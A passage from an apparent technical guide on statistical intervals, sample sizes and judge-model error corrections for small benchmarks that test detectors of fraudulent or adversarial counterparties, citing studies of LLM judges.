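The textbook interval for an observed rate p̂ in n cases is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

The normal-approximation interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent cases approximately follow a bell curve. Here it gives 0.81 to 0.99 for the true positive rate and 0.04 to 0.26 for the false positive rate.

The weak point is that the formula estimates the spread from p̂, which may itself be wrong. Wilson's interval, from 1927, uses the true rate p in the spread instead. It contains every p for which

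|p̂ − p| ≤ z√[p(1 − p)/n]

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, whose two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the TPR, the interval is (0.948 ± 0.105)/1.096, or 0.77 to 0.96. For the FPR, it is 0.07 to 0.29. Both intervals extend further towards 0.5 than away from it, because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room on one side.

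The difference matters most for a good detector. If the true FPR is 0.05, the detector will flag no one in 13% of tests with 40 legitimate cases, and the textbook interval will then run from 0 to 0. Across all such tests, the textbook interval contains the true FPR 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Wilson's.

### Simulations of small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem are unreliable for language-model benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred cases. The theorem describes large samples, but many newer benchmarks have only tens or hundreds of cases because expert-written cases are expensive. Large benchmarks are also often divided into small sub-tasks. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some of these intervals extended above 100% and others had zero width.

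Bowyer and colleagues tested how often each kind of interval contained the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

The *bootstrap*, often recommended because it doesn't assume a bell curve, also did badly. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed cases, with replacement, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. If a detector flags none of 40 legitimate cases, it flags none in any resample, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, just as the textbook one does.

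Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval performed well at every size. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true rate often enough but was wider than necessary.

Arawjo's newer simulations agree. They cover twelve true rates, seven of them within ten percentage points of 0 or 1, which is where the FPR of a usable detector should be. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate:

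| Cases | Textbook | Bootstrap | Wilson | Jeffreys (Bayesian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 95% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| 80 | 90% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% | 95% |

Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a sample size at which the textbook interval becomes safe, because that size depends on the true rate. There is little reason to look for one, since Wilson's interval takes no extra effort and is practically the same in large samples.

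### No false flags in 40 cases

Suppose the detector flags none of the 40 legitimate counterparties. If the true FPR were p, the chance of that would be (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.072, so the 95% upper limit on the FPR is 7.2%. For reasonably large n, this limit is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation, the *rule of three*, gives 7.5% here.

With no flags, Wilson's upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or 8.8%. This is higher than the rule of three's limit mostly because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% above its upper limit, whereas the rule of three leaves 5%.

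At a base rate of 1%, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 8.8% would give a precision of 9%, which is pessimistic in the same way as Tuzhykov's lower bounds. The NotInject results are also imprecise when split by number of trigger words, since zero false positives in 113 prompts is still consistent with an FPR of up to 3.3%.

### An interval for J

It may seem natural to combine the worst TPR with the worst FPR, which would give J a lower limit of 0.77 − 0.29 = 0.48. But the adversarial and legitimate cases are separate samples, and it would take bad luck in both at once to be that far off. Newcombe's method, from 1998, combines the two distances as if they were the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

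lower limit = J − √[(TPR − TPR_low)² + (FPR_high − FPR)²]

upper limit = J + √[(TPR_high − TPR)² + (FPR − FPR_low)²]

The subscripts refer to the Wilson limits. Here the lower limit is 0.75 − √(0.131² + 0.141²) = 0.56 and the upper is 0.75 + √(0.060² + 0.079²) = 0.85. Once you have the four Wilson limits, you can calculate Newcombe's interval in two spreadsheet cells, although Bowyer and colleagues call it harder to implement than the alternatives.

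Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, tested this method in simulated medical trials. With 20 healthy patients and 20 to 60 sick ones, the interval contained the true J in 91.5% to 99.7% of trials, depending on the setting. An alternative bootstrap interval never contained the true J when it was 0.9 and each group had 20 patients. The bootstrap method adds about two successes and two failures to each group before calculating J, so with groups of that size its estimate could not exceed 0.84.

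Shan's problem was harder than testing a classifier with fixed flags, because J in that study is the highest value at any threshold, and the threshold was chosen using the same patients J was calculated from. This probably explains some of the shortfall at the low end. The high end shows that the interval can be too cautious when J is large.

The same interval shows whether a detector has any skill. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (2025) recommends a one-sided test of whether J is above zero before treating a medical test as valid. With 40 cases on each side, a detector that flags about half of all cases needs an observed J of around 0.18 to pass, and a lower value is hard to distinguish from random flagging.

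### Simulating J from Beta distributions

The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every possible TPR from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 36 flags and 4 misses, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 36 + 1 and 4 + 1. The FPR follows a Beta distribution with parameters 6 + 1 and 34 + 1. To get an interval for J:

1. Draw 10,000 values from Beta(37, 5) for the TPR.
2. Draw 10,000 values from Beta(7, 35) for the FPR.
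3. Subtract each FPR from the corresponding TPR.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The result is about 0.55 to 0.85, nearly the same as Newcombe's. The separate intervals for the TPR and FPR match Wilson's to two decimal places.

The advantage is that the same draws can be used to estimate other quantities. About 93% of the differences exceed 0.6, so the probability that the detector's J is above 0.6 is about 93%, given the starting assumption. A confidence interval doesn't provide such a probability. Putting each pair of draws into the precision formula at a 1% base rate gives a range for precision of about 3% to 11%.

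Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals made this way performed well for the difference between two independent rates, such as J. The intervals also performed well for F1, where the bootstrap intervals were again too narrow. Their method for F1 treats the share of adversarial cases as random, so if the benchmark's author fixed that share at half, it is better to calculate F1 from the draws for TPR and FPR.

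The starting assumption somewhat affects results on small samples because it acts like two extra cases on each side, one flagged and one cleared. This lowers the average J from 0.75 to 0.71. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated models whose true rates clustered in one region, the intervals were too wide with few cases, but the effect soon faded as they added cases.

### What pairing does to the interval

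Newcombe's interval assumes that the two groups of cases are independent, which matched pairs are not. For pairs, let b be the number of correct pairs, c the number of reversed pairs and n the total. With correct pairs scored 1, reversed pairs −1 and tied pairs 0, J is the average score, (b − c)/n, and the average squared score is (b + c)/n. The variance of one score is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by n gives the variance of J:

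Var(J) = [b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n²

The square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error in J. Detectors E and F, from the discussion of matched pairs, both have a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40. With 100 pairs each:

| | Correct (b) | Reversed (c) | J | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.11 to 0.28 |
| F | 36 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.069 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
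| Either, ignoring the pairs | – | – | 0.20 | 0.069 | 0.06 to 0.33 |

Pairing shortens E's interval by about 40% but doesn't shorten F's. E gives both versions of a case the same verdict in 80 of the 100 pairs, so chance variation in the choice of topics affects its TPR and FPR in much the same way and largely cancels out of J. F's two verdicts are independent, so they have no shared variation to cancel.

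In general, pairing shortens the interval if the both-flagged rate is higher than TPR × FPR, as it was for nearly all of the 68 models tested on pairs of code functions. If the rate is lower, pairing lengthens the interval, and ignoring the pairs would make J look more certain than it is.

Using matched pairs can do little to reduce the standard error of J for a very good detector. If the 80 cases in the main example were 40 matched pairs, the detector must have flagged both versions in 2 to 6 of them. With 6 such pairs, the standard error would fall only from 0.074 to 0.068. With 2, it would rise to 0.098.

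(The intervals for E and F use an adjustment by Bonett and Price, which adds one correct pair and one reversed pair before applying the variance formula. Without it, a detector that ties on every pair would get an interval of zero width.)

Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired yes-or-no results. In simulations, its lowest coverage in any setting was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for a Bayesian method for pairs that Bowyer and colleagues proposed. This is weak evidence for preferring Bonett–Price, because each setting had only 300 simulated benchmarks and either figure could be off by a few points. The Bayesian method also detected slightly more of the real differences. But Bonett–Price can be computed on a pocket calculator, and Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 cases. Bootstrap intervals were again too narrow, even with 100 pairs.

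### McNemar's test

*McNemar's test* treats each pair with differing verdicts as a coin toss, because a detector with no skill is equally likely to get such a pair right or reverse it. Suppose a detector gets 12 of 40 pairs right, reverses 4, and gives both members of each remaining pair the same verdict. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 in 16 tosses, in either direction, is 0.077.

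This exact version is too strict with small counts. The *mid-p* version counts only half the probability of the observed split and its mirror image, which lowers the p-value to 0.049. In Arawjo's simulations with a 5% limit on false alarms, the exact test had a false alarm rate of 1.0% and found 28% of real differences, compared with 1.9% and 33% for the mid-p version. The mid-p version also tends to agree with the Bonett–Price interval, which runs from 0.001 to 0.38 in this example.

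The test ignores tied pairs, so twelve correct and four reversed pairs give the same p-value in a set of 40 pairs as in a set of 4,000, although J is 0.20 in the smaller set and 0.002 in the larger. Reports should therefore give J and its interval alongside the p-value.

### Two detectors on the same cases

Suppose a second detector, tested on the same 80 counterparties, flags 33 of the adversarial ones and 1 of the legitimate ones. Its J is 0.80, against 0.75 for the first. Since both detectors saw the same cases, only those on which they disagree say anything about the difference:

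| | Only the first flags it | Only the second flags it | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial cases | 4 | 1 | TPR: −0.075 |
| Legitimate cases | 5 | 0 | FPR: −0.125 |

The difference in J is −0.075 + 0.125 = 0.05. The paired variance formula applies to each row separately, with the two disagreement counts as b and c and n = 40. The square root of the sum of the two variances is the standard error, 0.076. Treating the detectors as if they had been tested on different cases would give 0.098.

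Even with the smaller figure, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.10 to 0.20. (Using the Bonett–Price adjustment on each row and combining the rows by Newcombe's method gives −0.12 to 0.22.) We therefore can't tell from this test which detector has the higher J.

Testing the two rates separately is more informative. McNemar's mid-p is 0.03 for the false flags and 0.22 for the detections. So the second detector probably flags fewer honest parties, but it is unclear whether it also misses more frauds. That may be enough for an operator who cares mostly about false flags.

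Testers should publish every detector's verdict on every case, because detectors can't be compared case by case from totals alone. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* gives a test for comparing two values of J, but it is designed for separate groups of patients and would ignore the fact that the detectors here judge the same cases.

Comparing many detectors also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Eight detectors make 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and the 28 tests were independent, at least one difference would be significant at the 5% level 76% of the time. For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which for 28 comparisons replaces 1.96 with about 3.12 and makes each interval 1.6 times as wide. For p-values, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure below 30 cases and usually the Romano–Wolf procedure above that.

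For suspicion scores, *DeLong's method* compares two AUCs in much the same way. Each adversarial case gets a number for each detector, which is the share of legitimate cases it outscores, with ties counting half. Each legitimate case gets the share of adversarial cases that outscore it. The average of either set of numbers is the AUC. To compare two detectors:

1. For each case, subtract the first detector's number from the second's.
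2. Find the variance of these differences among the adversarial cases, and divide it by the number of adversarial cases.
3. Do the same for the legitimate cases.
4. Add the two results and take the square root, which is the standard error of the difference in AUC.

The same steps apply directly to a single AUC. The AUC for the ten sellers in the earlier ROC curve example was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.12. The 95% interval would run from 0.62 to 1.10, but an AUC cannot exceed 1, so five cases in each class are too few.

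The alternative, a *paired bootstrap*, resamples the adversarial and legitimate cases separately, keeps both detectors' scores for each case together, and recalculates the difference in AUC each time. The failures that Bowyer et al. and Arawjo found were worst for yes-or-no results. Arawjo's bootstrap intervals for graded scores came much closer to 95%, but those simulations compared average scores, not AUCs. With a few dozen cases, it is worth running both methods to see if they agree.

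### Cases that share a template

Every formula so far assumes that the cases on each side are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the author made the 40 legitimate cases by filling in eight templates five times each, and five of the six false flags came from the overdue-invoice template. The detector seems to have one recurring error with invoices, and the FPR depends heavily on whether the author wrote that template.

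A *clustered standard error* takes this into account. For each template, subtract the number of false flags expected at the average FPR from the number observed. With five cases per template and an FPR of 0.15, the expected number is 0.75. The invoice template is 4.25 above it, the template with the other false flag is 0.25 above, and the remaining six are each 0.75 below. The standard error is the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the number of cases:

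√(4.25² + 0.25² + 6 × 0.75²) / 40 = 0.116

Ignoring the templates gives a standard error of 0.056. Accounting for them roughly doubles it, which means the 40 cases carry about as much information as nine or ten independent ones. The Wilson interval runs from 0.03 to 0.47 with n = 9.5, compared with 0.07 to 0.29 with n = 40.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate, varying around an overall rate, produced intervals that contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The comparison favored this model because they had generated the data from a model of the same form. Still, it is the best of the methods they tried, and they published the code.

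Another common choice is the *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole templates instead of single cases. If adversarial and legitimate cases share templates, each draw of a template must include all its cases of both kinds. This method works well with many templates and needs no statistical model.

Resampling templates works badly when there are only eight. In 10% of resamples, neither of the two templates with false flags is drawn, so the interval for the FPR runs from 0 to 0.40. The true FPR cannot be zero, because the detector has already flagged six honest parties. Resampling also cannot account for kinds of messages that the author never wrote. If the benchmark had left out the invoice template, nothing in the interval would have shown that it was missing.

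The solution is to write more templates rather than more cases per template. Forty legitimate cases from 40 situations are much better evidence of how a detector performs than 400 cases from eight situations.

Treating repeated runs as separate cases also makes the interval too narrow. If the tester runs each of the 40 legitimate cases ten times and gets 60 flags in 400 runs, Wilson's formula with n = 400 gives an interval of 0.12 to 0.19 for the FPR. But the sample still contains only 40 counterparties. If the detector gives the same answer nearly every time, the extra runs add almost no information, and the correct interval is still about 0.07 to 0.29.

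The simplest remedy is to take a majority vote of the runs for each case. This measures the performance of a detector that uses majority voting, so it is the right choice only if the operator will use the detector that way. Otherwise, the tester can score each case by the share of its runs that were flagged and calculate the interval from those 40 scores. Repeated runs help if the detector's answers vary a lot from run to run, but they remove only that variation, not the uncertainty from having few cases.

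### How many cases to collect

The next table shows how the 95% intervals change as the benchmark grows, with the TPR held at 0.90 and the FPR at 0.15. The last column gives the Wilson upper limit on the FPR for a detector that makes no false flags. All the figures assume independent cases.

| Cases on each side | TPR | FPR | J | FPR limit after no false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70–0.97 | 0.05–0.36 | 0.46–0.87 | 16.1% |
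| 40 | 0.77–0.96 | 0.07–0.29 | 0.56–0.85 | 8.8% |
| 100 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.64–0.82 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.11–0.21 | 0.68–0.80 | 1.9% |
| 400 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.70–0.79 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.13–0.17 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.4% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. Twenty cases on each side are enough to identify a detector that flags everyone, but not to choose between two decent ones. If the two detectors compared above kept disagreeing at the same rate, an observed difference of 0.05 in J would only just be significant with about 350 cases on each side. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 720 on each side.

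These numbers apply to each group reported separately. If ordinary and hard legitimate sellers have separate FPRs, each group needs enough cases of its own.

A tester with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide it. The standard error of J is smallest when

adversarial cases / legitimate cases = √[TPR(1 − TPR)] / √[FPR(1 − FPR)]

In the example, this ratio is 0.30/0.36, so the best division of 80 cases is about 37 adversarial and 43 legitimate. An even split is almost as good and doesn't require guessing the two rates in advance. If one kind of case costs four times as much to collect, the tester should collect about half as many of that kind as the formula suggests.

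The answer changes if the operator wants to know how many flags will be right. Precision depends on the ratio of TPR to FPR, and a few false flags more or less can double or halve a small FPR, whereas a TPR near 0.90 can't change by much in proportion. To estimate precision as accurately as possible, the ratio of adversarial to legitimate cases should be

√[(1 − TPR)/TPR] / √[(1 − FPR)/FPR]

which is 0.14 here, or about 10 adversarial cases and 70 legitimate ones. That is too lopsided for most purposes, since ten frauds would leave the TPR nearly unknown, but it shows which side deserves the extra cases when frauds are rare.

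A workable rule for the minimum number of legitimate cases is 4 divided by the highest FPR the operator could accept. An operator who can accept 1% needs at least 400, because with fewer than about 380, even zero false flags wouldn't rule out a higher rate. More cases are needed if a detector could make a few false flags and still be acceptable, because two false flags in 400 cases give a Wilson upper limit of 1.8%. The rest of the budget can go to adversarial cases until they match the number of legitimate ones, and then be split equally between the two. If the budget doesn't cover 400 legitimate cases, the tester can still compare detectors by J, but shouldn't claim that any of them has an FPR below 1%.

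## How the judge model changes the scores

Every score and interval so far assumes that the detector's verdicts were recorded correctly. Suppose a purchasing agent answers a seller with "Happy to go ahead once your bank confirms the account name." Readers might disagree about whether this counts as a flag or as ordinary care. Many benchmarks leave such decisions to a judge model, and its mistakes cause errors in the TPR and FPR.

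### Three jobs for a judge model

Language models do three different jobs in these tests:

| Job | Example of a mistake | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the detector's reply | Counts "send me the invoice" as a flag | Wrong TPR or FPR |
| Labelling the counterparty | Calls an honest seller adversarial | The case joins the wrong group |
| Acting as the detector | Flags an honest seller | A genuine false positive |

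When the model is the detector, its mistakes are what the test is meant to measure, and correcting for them would hide the result.

Labelling mistakes mix the two groups. Let *a* be the share of supposedly adversarial cases that are really legitimate, and *b* the share of supposedly legitimate cases that are really adversarial. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's verdicts, then

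observed TPR = (1 − *a*) × TPR + *a* × FPR

observed FPR = (1 − *b*) × FPR + *b* × TPR

and the observed J is (1 − *a* − *b*) × J. With 5% wrong labels on each side, a J of 0.75 falls to 0.675.

If one model both labels the cases and acts as the detector, its mistakes in the two roles are far from independent. If it gives the same answers both times, it gets a J of 1 no matter how many frauds it misread.

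### A judge that errs equally on both sides

Now suppose the labels are right and the judge only reads replies. Let q₁ be its sensitivity, the share of real flags that it reads as flags, and q₀ its specificity, the share of clearances that it reads as clearances. (Human readers with written rules decide what counts as a real flag.) The judge's count of flags then includes the real flags it recognises and the clearances it misreads:

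observed TPR = q₁ × TPR + (1 − q₀)(1 − TPR) = (1 − q₀) + (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × TPR

The same formula holds for the FPR. Subtracting one from the other removes the first term:

observed J = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true J

The factor q₁ + q₀ − 1 is the judge's own J, called K here to distinguish it from the detector's J. If a detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.15, and the judge has q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.85, then K is 0.80. The observed TPR drops only slightly, to 0.87, but the observed FPR nearly doubles to 0.27, so the detector's J falls from 0.75 to 0.60.

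A judge of this kind never inflates J, because K can't exceed 1. It also leaves the expected ranking of detectors by J unchanged, because it shrinks every J by the same factor. But no detector can have an expected FPR below 1 − q₀, so with this judge, even a detector that never flags an honest seller would appear to flag 15% of them.

An overall error rate can obscure errors that run mostly in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points each. The model erred on 4.7% of the points overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected 0.1% of those present. If a judge misread clearances as flags that often, even a detector that never wrongly flagged anyone would have a measured FPR of about 10%.

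### When the errors differ between the sides

Suppose a judge can see that a seller is legitimate, and it therefore reads half of the detector's flags on honest sellers as sensible advice. It makes no other mistakes, so every TPR is right and every FPR is half what it should be:

| Detector | TPR | True FPR | True J | Observed FPR | Observed J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.725 |
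| Suspicious | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Flags everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This judge raises every detector's J, ranks the suspicious detector above the careful one, and gives a detector with no skill a J of 0.50. So if the judge overlooks false flags, scoring by J doesn't keep a test from rewarding suspicion of everyone.

With the subscript A for the adversarial side and L for the legitimate side, the general formula is

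observed J = K_A × TPR − K_L × FPR + (q₀L − q₀A)

If K_A and K_L are equal, the judge rescales J and adds a constant, which does not change the ranking. If they differ, the judge gives one rate more weight than the other.

The judge's error rates can also vary between detectors, even if the judge would treat identical replies the same way. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which studies judges of successive versions of an AI agent, points out that a new version may succeed on tasks where success is harder to recognise. The judge's sensitivity then falls, even though it isn't biased against the new version. Similarly, a better detector might catch subtler frauds and word its warnings about them more tentatively, so the judge misses more of its flags.

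### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the tester knows q₁ and q₀, solving the formula for the true rate undoes the errors. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For the judge with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.85, the TPR is (0.87 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80 = 0.90, and the FPR is (0.27 + 0.85 − 1)/0.80 = 0.15.

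Each rate should be corrected with the judge's error rates on the same class of cases, adversarial or legitimate. The judge that could see the labels made no mistakes on adversarial cases, so using its error rates from those cases would leave the suspicious detector's FPR at 0.20. On legitimate cases, q₁ is 0.5 and q₀ is 1, so the corrected FPR is 0.20/0.5 = 0.40, which is the true value.

Correcting for the judge's errors changes small rates the most, proportionally. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the correction leaves an observed rate of 20% almost unchanged but lowers 5% to 2.1%. An observed rate of 3% would become slightly negative, which means that the judge's mistakes alone could account for all of it.

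The correction also can't recover flags if the judge reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that screened conversations held by transaction agents and found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the judge's true error rates are.

### The uncertainty that a correction adds

In practice the tester has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from replies that people have read. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it rests on this variance:

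Var = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + r² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n replies, r is the corrected rate, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real flags and real clearances in the hand-labelled sample. The first term is the sampling variation in the test cases. The other two come from uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Dividing by K² magnifies all three, so if the numerators stay the same, a judge with a K of 0.4 gives intervals at least twice as wide as one with a K of 0.8.

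Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling about ten replies of each type first, then dividing the remaining labelling to make the interval as short as possible. For a good detector, this mostly means checking flags on the adversarial side and clearances on the legitimate side, which already make up most of a random sample from each side.

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the hand labels only to find the judge's error rates. But if people have read a random sample of the detector's replies, their labels also estimate the TPR and FPR directly. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes use of this. It takes the judge's rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overcounted flags in the hand-labelled sample. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the hand-labelled rate instead:

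estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on the hand-labelled ones)

The tester chooses λ, the weight given to the judge, to minimize the variance of the estimated score. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the hand labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any estimator can be without further assumptions.

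To see how much this matters, suppose a detector has given 300 replies on each side, and people have labelled a random 100 of each. With the same detector and judge as before, the formulas give these 95% intervals around a J of 0.75:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, treating q₁ and q₀ as exact | ±0.10 |
| Rogan–Gladen, including their uncertainty | ±0.14 |
| PPI | ±0.11 |
| The hand labels alone | ±0.09 |
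| PPI++ | ±0.08 |

The first interval is too narrow because it ignores errors in q₁ and q₀. Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge, and even an unlimited number of judged replies would only narrow its interval to about ±0.10. PPI++ does better than ignoring the judge, but the improvement is modest, equivalent to adding about 43 hand labels on each side.

The advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that a tester can reuse q₁ and q₀ on a new set of replies. Lee and colleagues show that the method stays unbiased when the share of real flags differs between the hand-labelled sample and the test, while alternatives such as PPI can become biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that calibrating graded judge scores against human labels gave more precise estimates, but that the Rogan–Gladen approach was more robust when testers couldn't control which cases people labelled.

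### When the correction points the wrong way

Carrying q₁ and q₀ over to new replies works only if the judge errs at the same rates on those replies. One simulation in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used a judge whose error rates differed between two models, with a K of 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other, which was 5 points more accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison more biased than leaving them uncorrected.

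He found the same problem in real data. Mistral Large judged the answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Its K in mathematics was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but in biology it was 0.09 and 0.38. A K of 0.09 magnifies any mismatch about elevenfold. In biology, one comparison that used the same error rates for both models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

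Fiedler recommends reporting K for each model, with an interval for the difference. A small sample could easily miss a difference, so an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. Checking also requires hand labels for every model, which is much of the work that sharing was supposed to save. For detectors, this means labelling some replies from each one, particularly if one gives blunt verdicts and another gives hedged ones.

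Separate corrections don't settle every comparison either. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), these corrections reduced the difference between two test conditions from 0.113 to 0.032, and the interval for the corrected difference included zero. A larger hand-checked sample would have narrowed the interval, but it would not have shown that the 288 checked answers were representative of the 300 in the comparison.

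The choice of replies to label matters for the same reason. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) notes that error rates measured on a convenience sample will mislead if the labelling model makes more errors on some kinds of content than others. A tester who labels only short, clear replies will overestimate the judge's accuracy.

### Replacing a verdict line with a judge

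In their study of paired code functions, Cichoń and Dmitruk compared three open judge models with a simple program that read the verdict line at the top of each answer. They gave the judges the full answers and told them to report what each analysis concluded, not to assess the code.

The median change in pair correctness after the switch was only 0.001, but changes for individual models ranged from −0.11 to +0.17. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B typically matched the verdict line on 99.9% of a model's answers, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 96.8%.

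When gpt-oss-120b misread a detector's verdict, it almost always changed "not vulnerable" to "vulnerable". For Qwen3.6-27B, it disagreed with the verdict line 728 times, 450 of them on repaired functions, turning correct pairs into pairs with both functions flagged. It also cut GPT-5.2's pair correctness from 0.111 to 0.064. A detector with some skill clears more repaired functions than flawed ones, so a judge that misreads the same share of clearances in both groups will make more errors on the repaired functions. The higher count there therefore doesn't show that the judge was more likely to misread a clearance when the function had been repaired.

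Scores rose most for a version of gpt-oss-20b modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. Its verdict line was "vulnerable" for both functions in 99% of pairs, but the judges' labels matched that line only 63–66% of the time. Using the judges' labels instead of the verdict line raised its pair correctness from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18. The lower figure is the relevant one if software will act on the verdict line, though the higher figures might be closer if a person will read the whole analysis.

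Grok 4.3, used as a judge, returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs it was given. The program also made errors, missing 14.1% of one model's verdicts because they were in bold type. Allowing for bold type raised that model's pair correctness from 0.083 to 0.114.

### Judges with an answer key

Showing a judge the true label is like giving it an answer key. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how an answer key affects models that check reasoning. They collected 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 hard physics questions, and worked out which solutions contained a false step. Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then flagged the solutions they thought contained an error.

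Without a key, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the flawed solutions and 92.2% of the sound ones. Flagging almost every solution gave it the highest recall of the eight but a J of only 0.05.

A correct answer key raised the average balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80. Nearly all of the gain came from comparing final answers. Recall rose by 0.299 on solutions with a wrong final answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, recall changed by −0.083, with an interval from −0.196 to 0.030. A program that flags every solution whose final answer differs from the key would have reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 without checking any reasoning.

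Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the models false answer keys. For 82 flawed solutions, the false key matched each solution's wrong answer. The flagging rate was 0.659 lower than with the true key and 0.389 lower than with no key. For 50 sound solutions, a key that contradicted the right answer raised the flagging rate by 0.580. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the models blamed a step in the reasoning and not just the conclusion. They apparently found fault with sound steps because the answer didn't match the key.

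False answer keys also affected stronger models. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without a key but only 19% with the false one. False keys also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had an official answer that was wrong or physically defective.

Deciding whether a reply contains a flag is easier than checking physics, so the effect may be much smaller for a judge that only reads replies. But a judge that has been told a seller is a fraud may be more likely to read a vague reply as a warning, and the label may be wrong.

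### Whether judges notice the change that matters

Hiding the label won't help a judge that has too little evidence. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted single errors into correct records of AI agents working with simulated hospital data. An agent might skip a required laboratory test or order ten times the right dose. Six open models then judged 416 faulty records and the 193 correct records they were made from, seeing each record separately. The main measure, J, is correct pairs (the judge flags only the faulty record) minus reversed pairs (it flags only the correct one).

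These are the averages when the instructions told the judges to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | J, final answer unchanged | J, final answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the hospital system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

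Judges that saw only the answer flagged more than half of the correct records (56% with a more general instruction) and did no better than chance at telling them from incorrect ones. They couldn't detect even errors that changed the answer, because they had nothing to compare it with. A judge that labels sellers from their messages alone would have the same problem if the lie were in an invoice it couldn't open.

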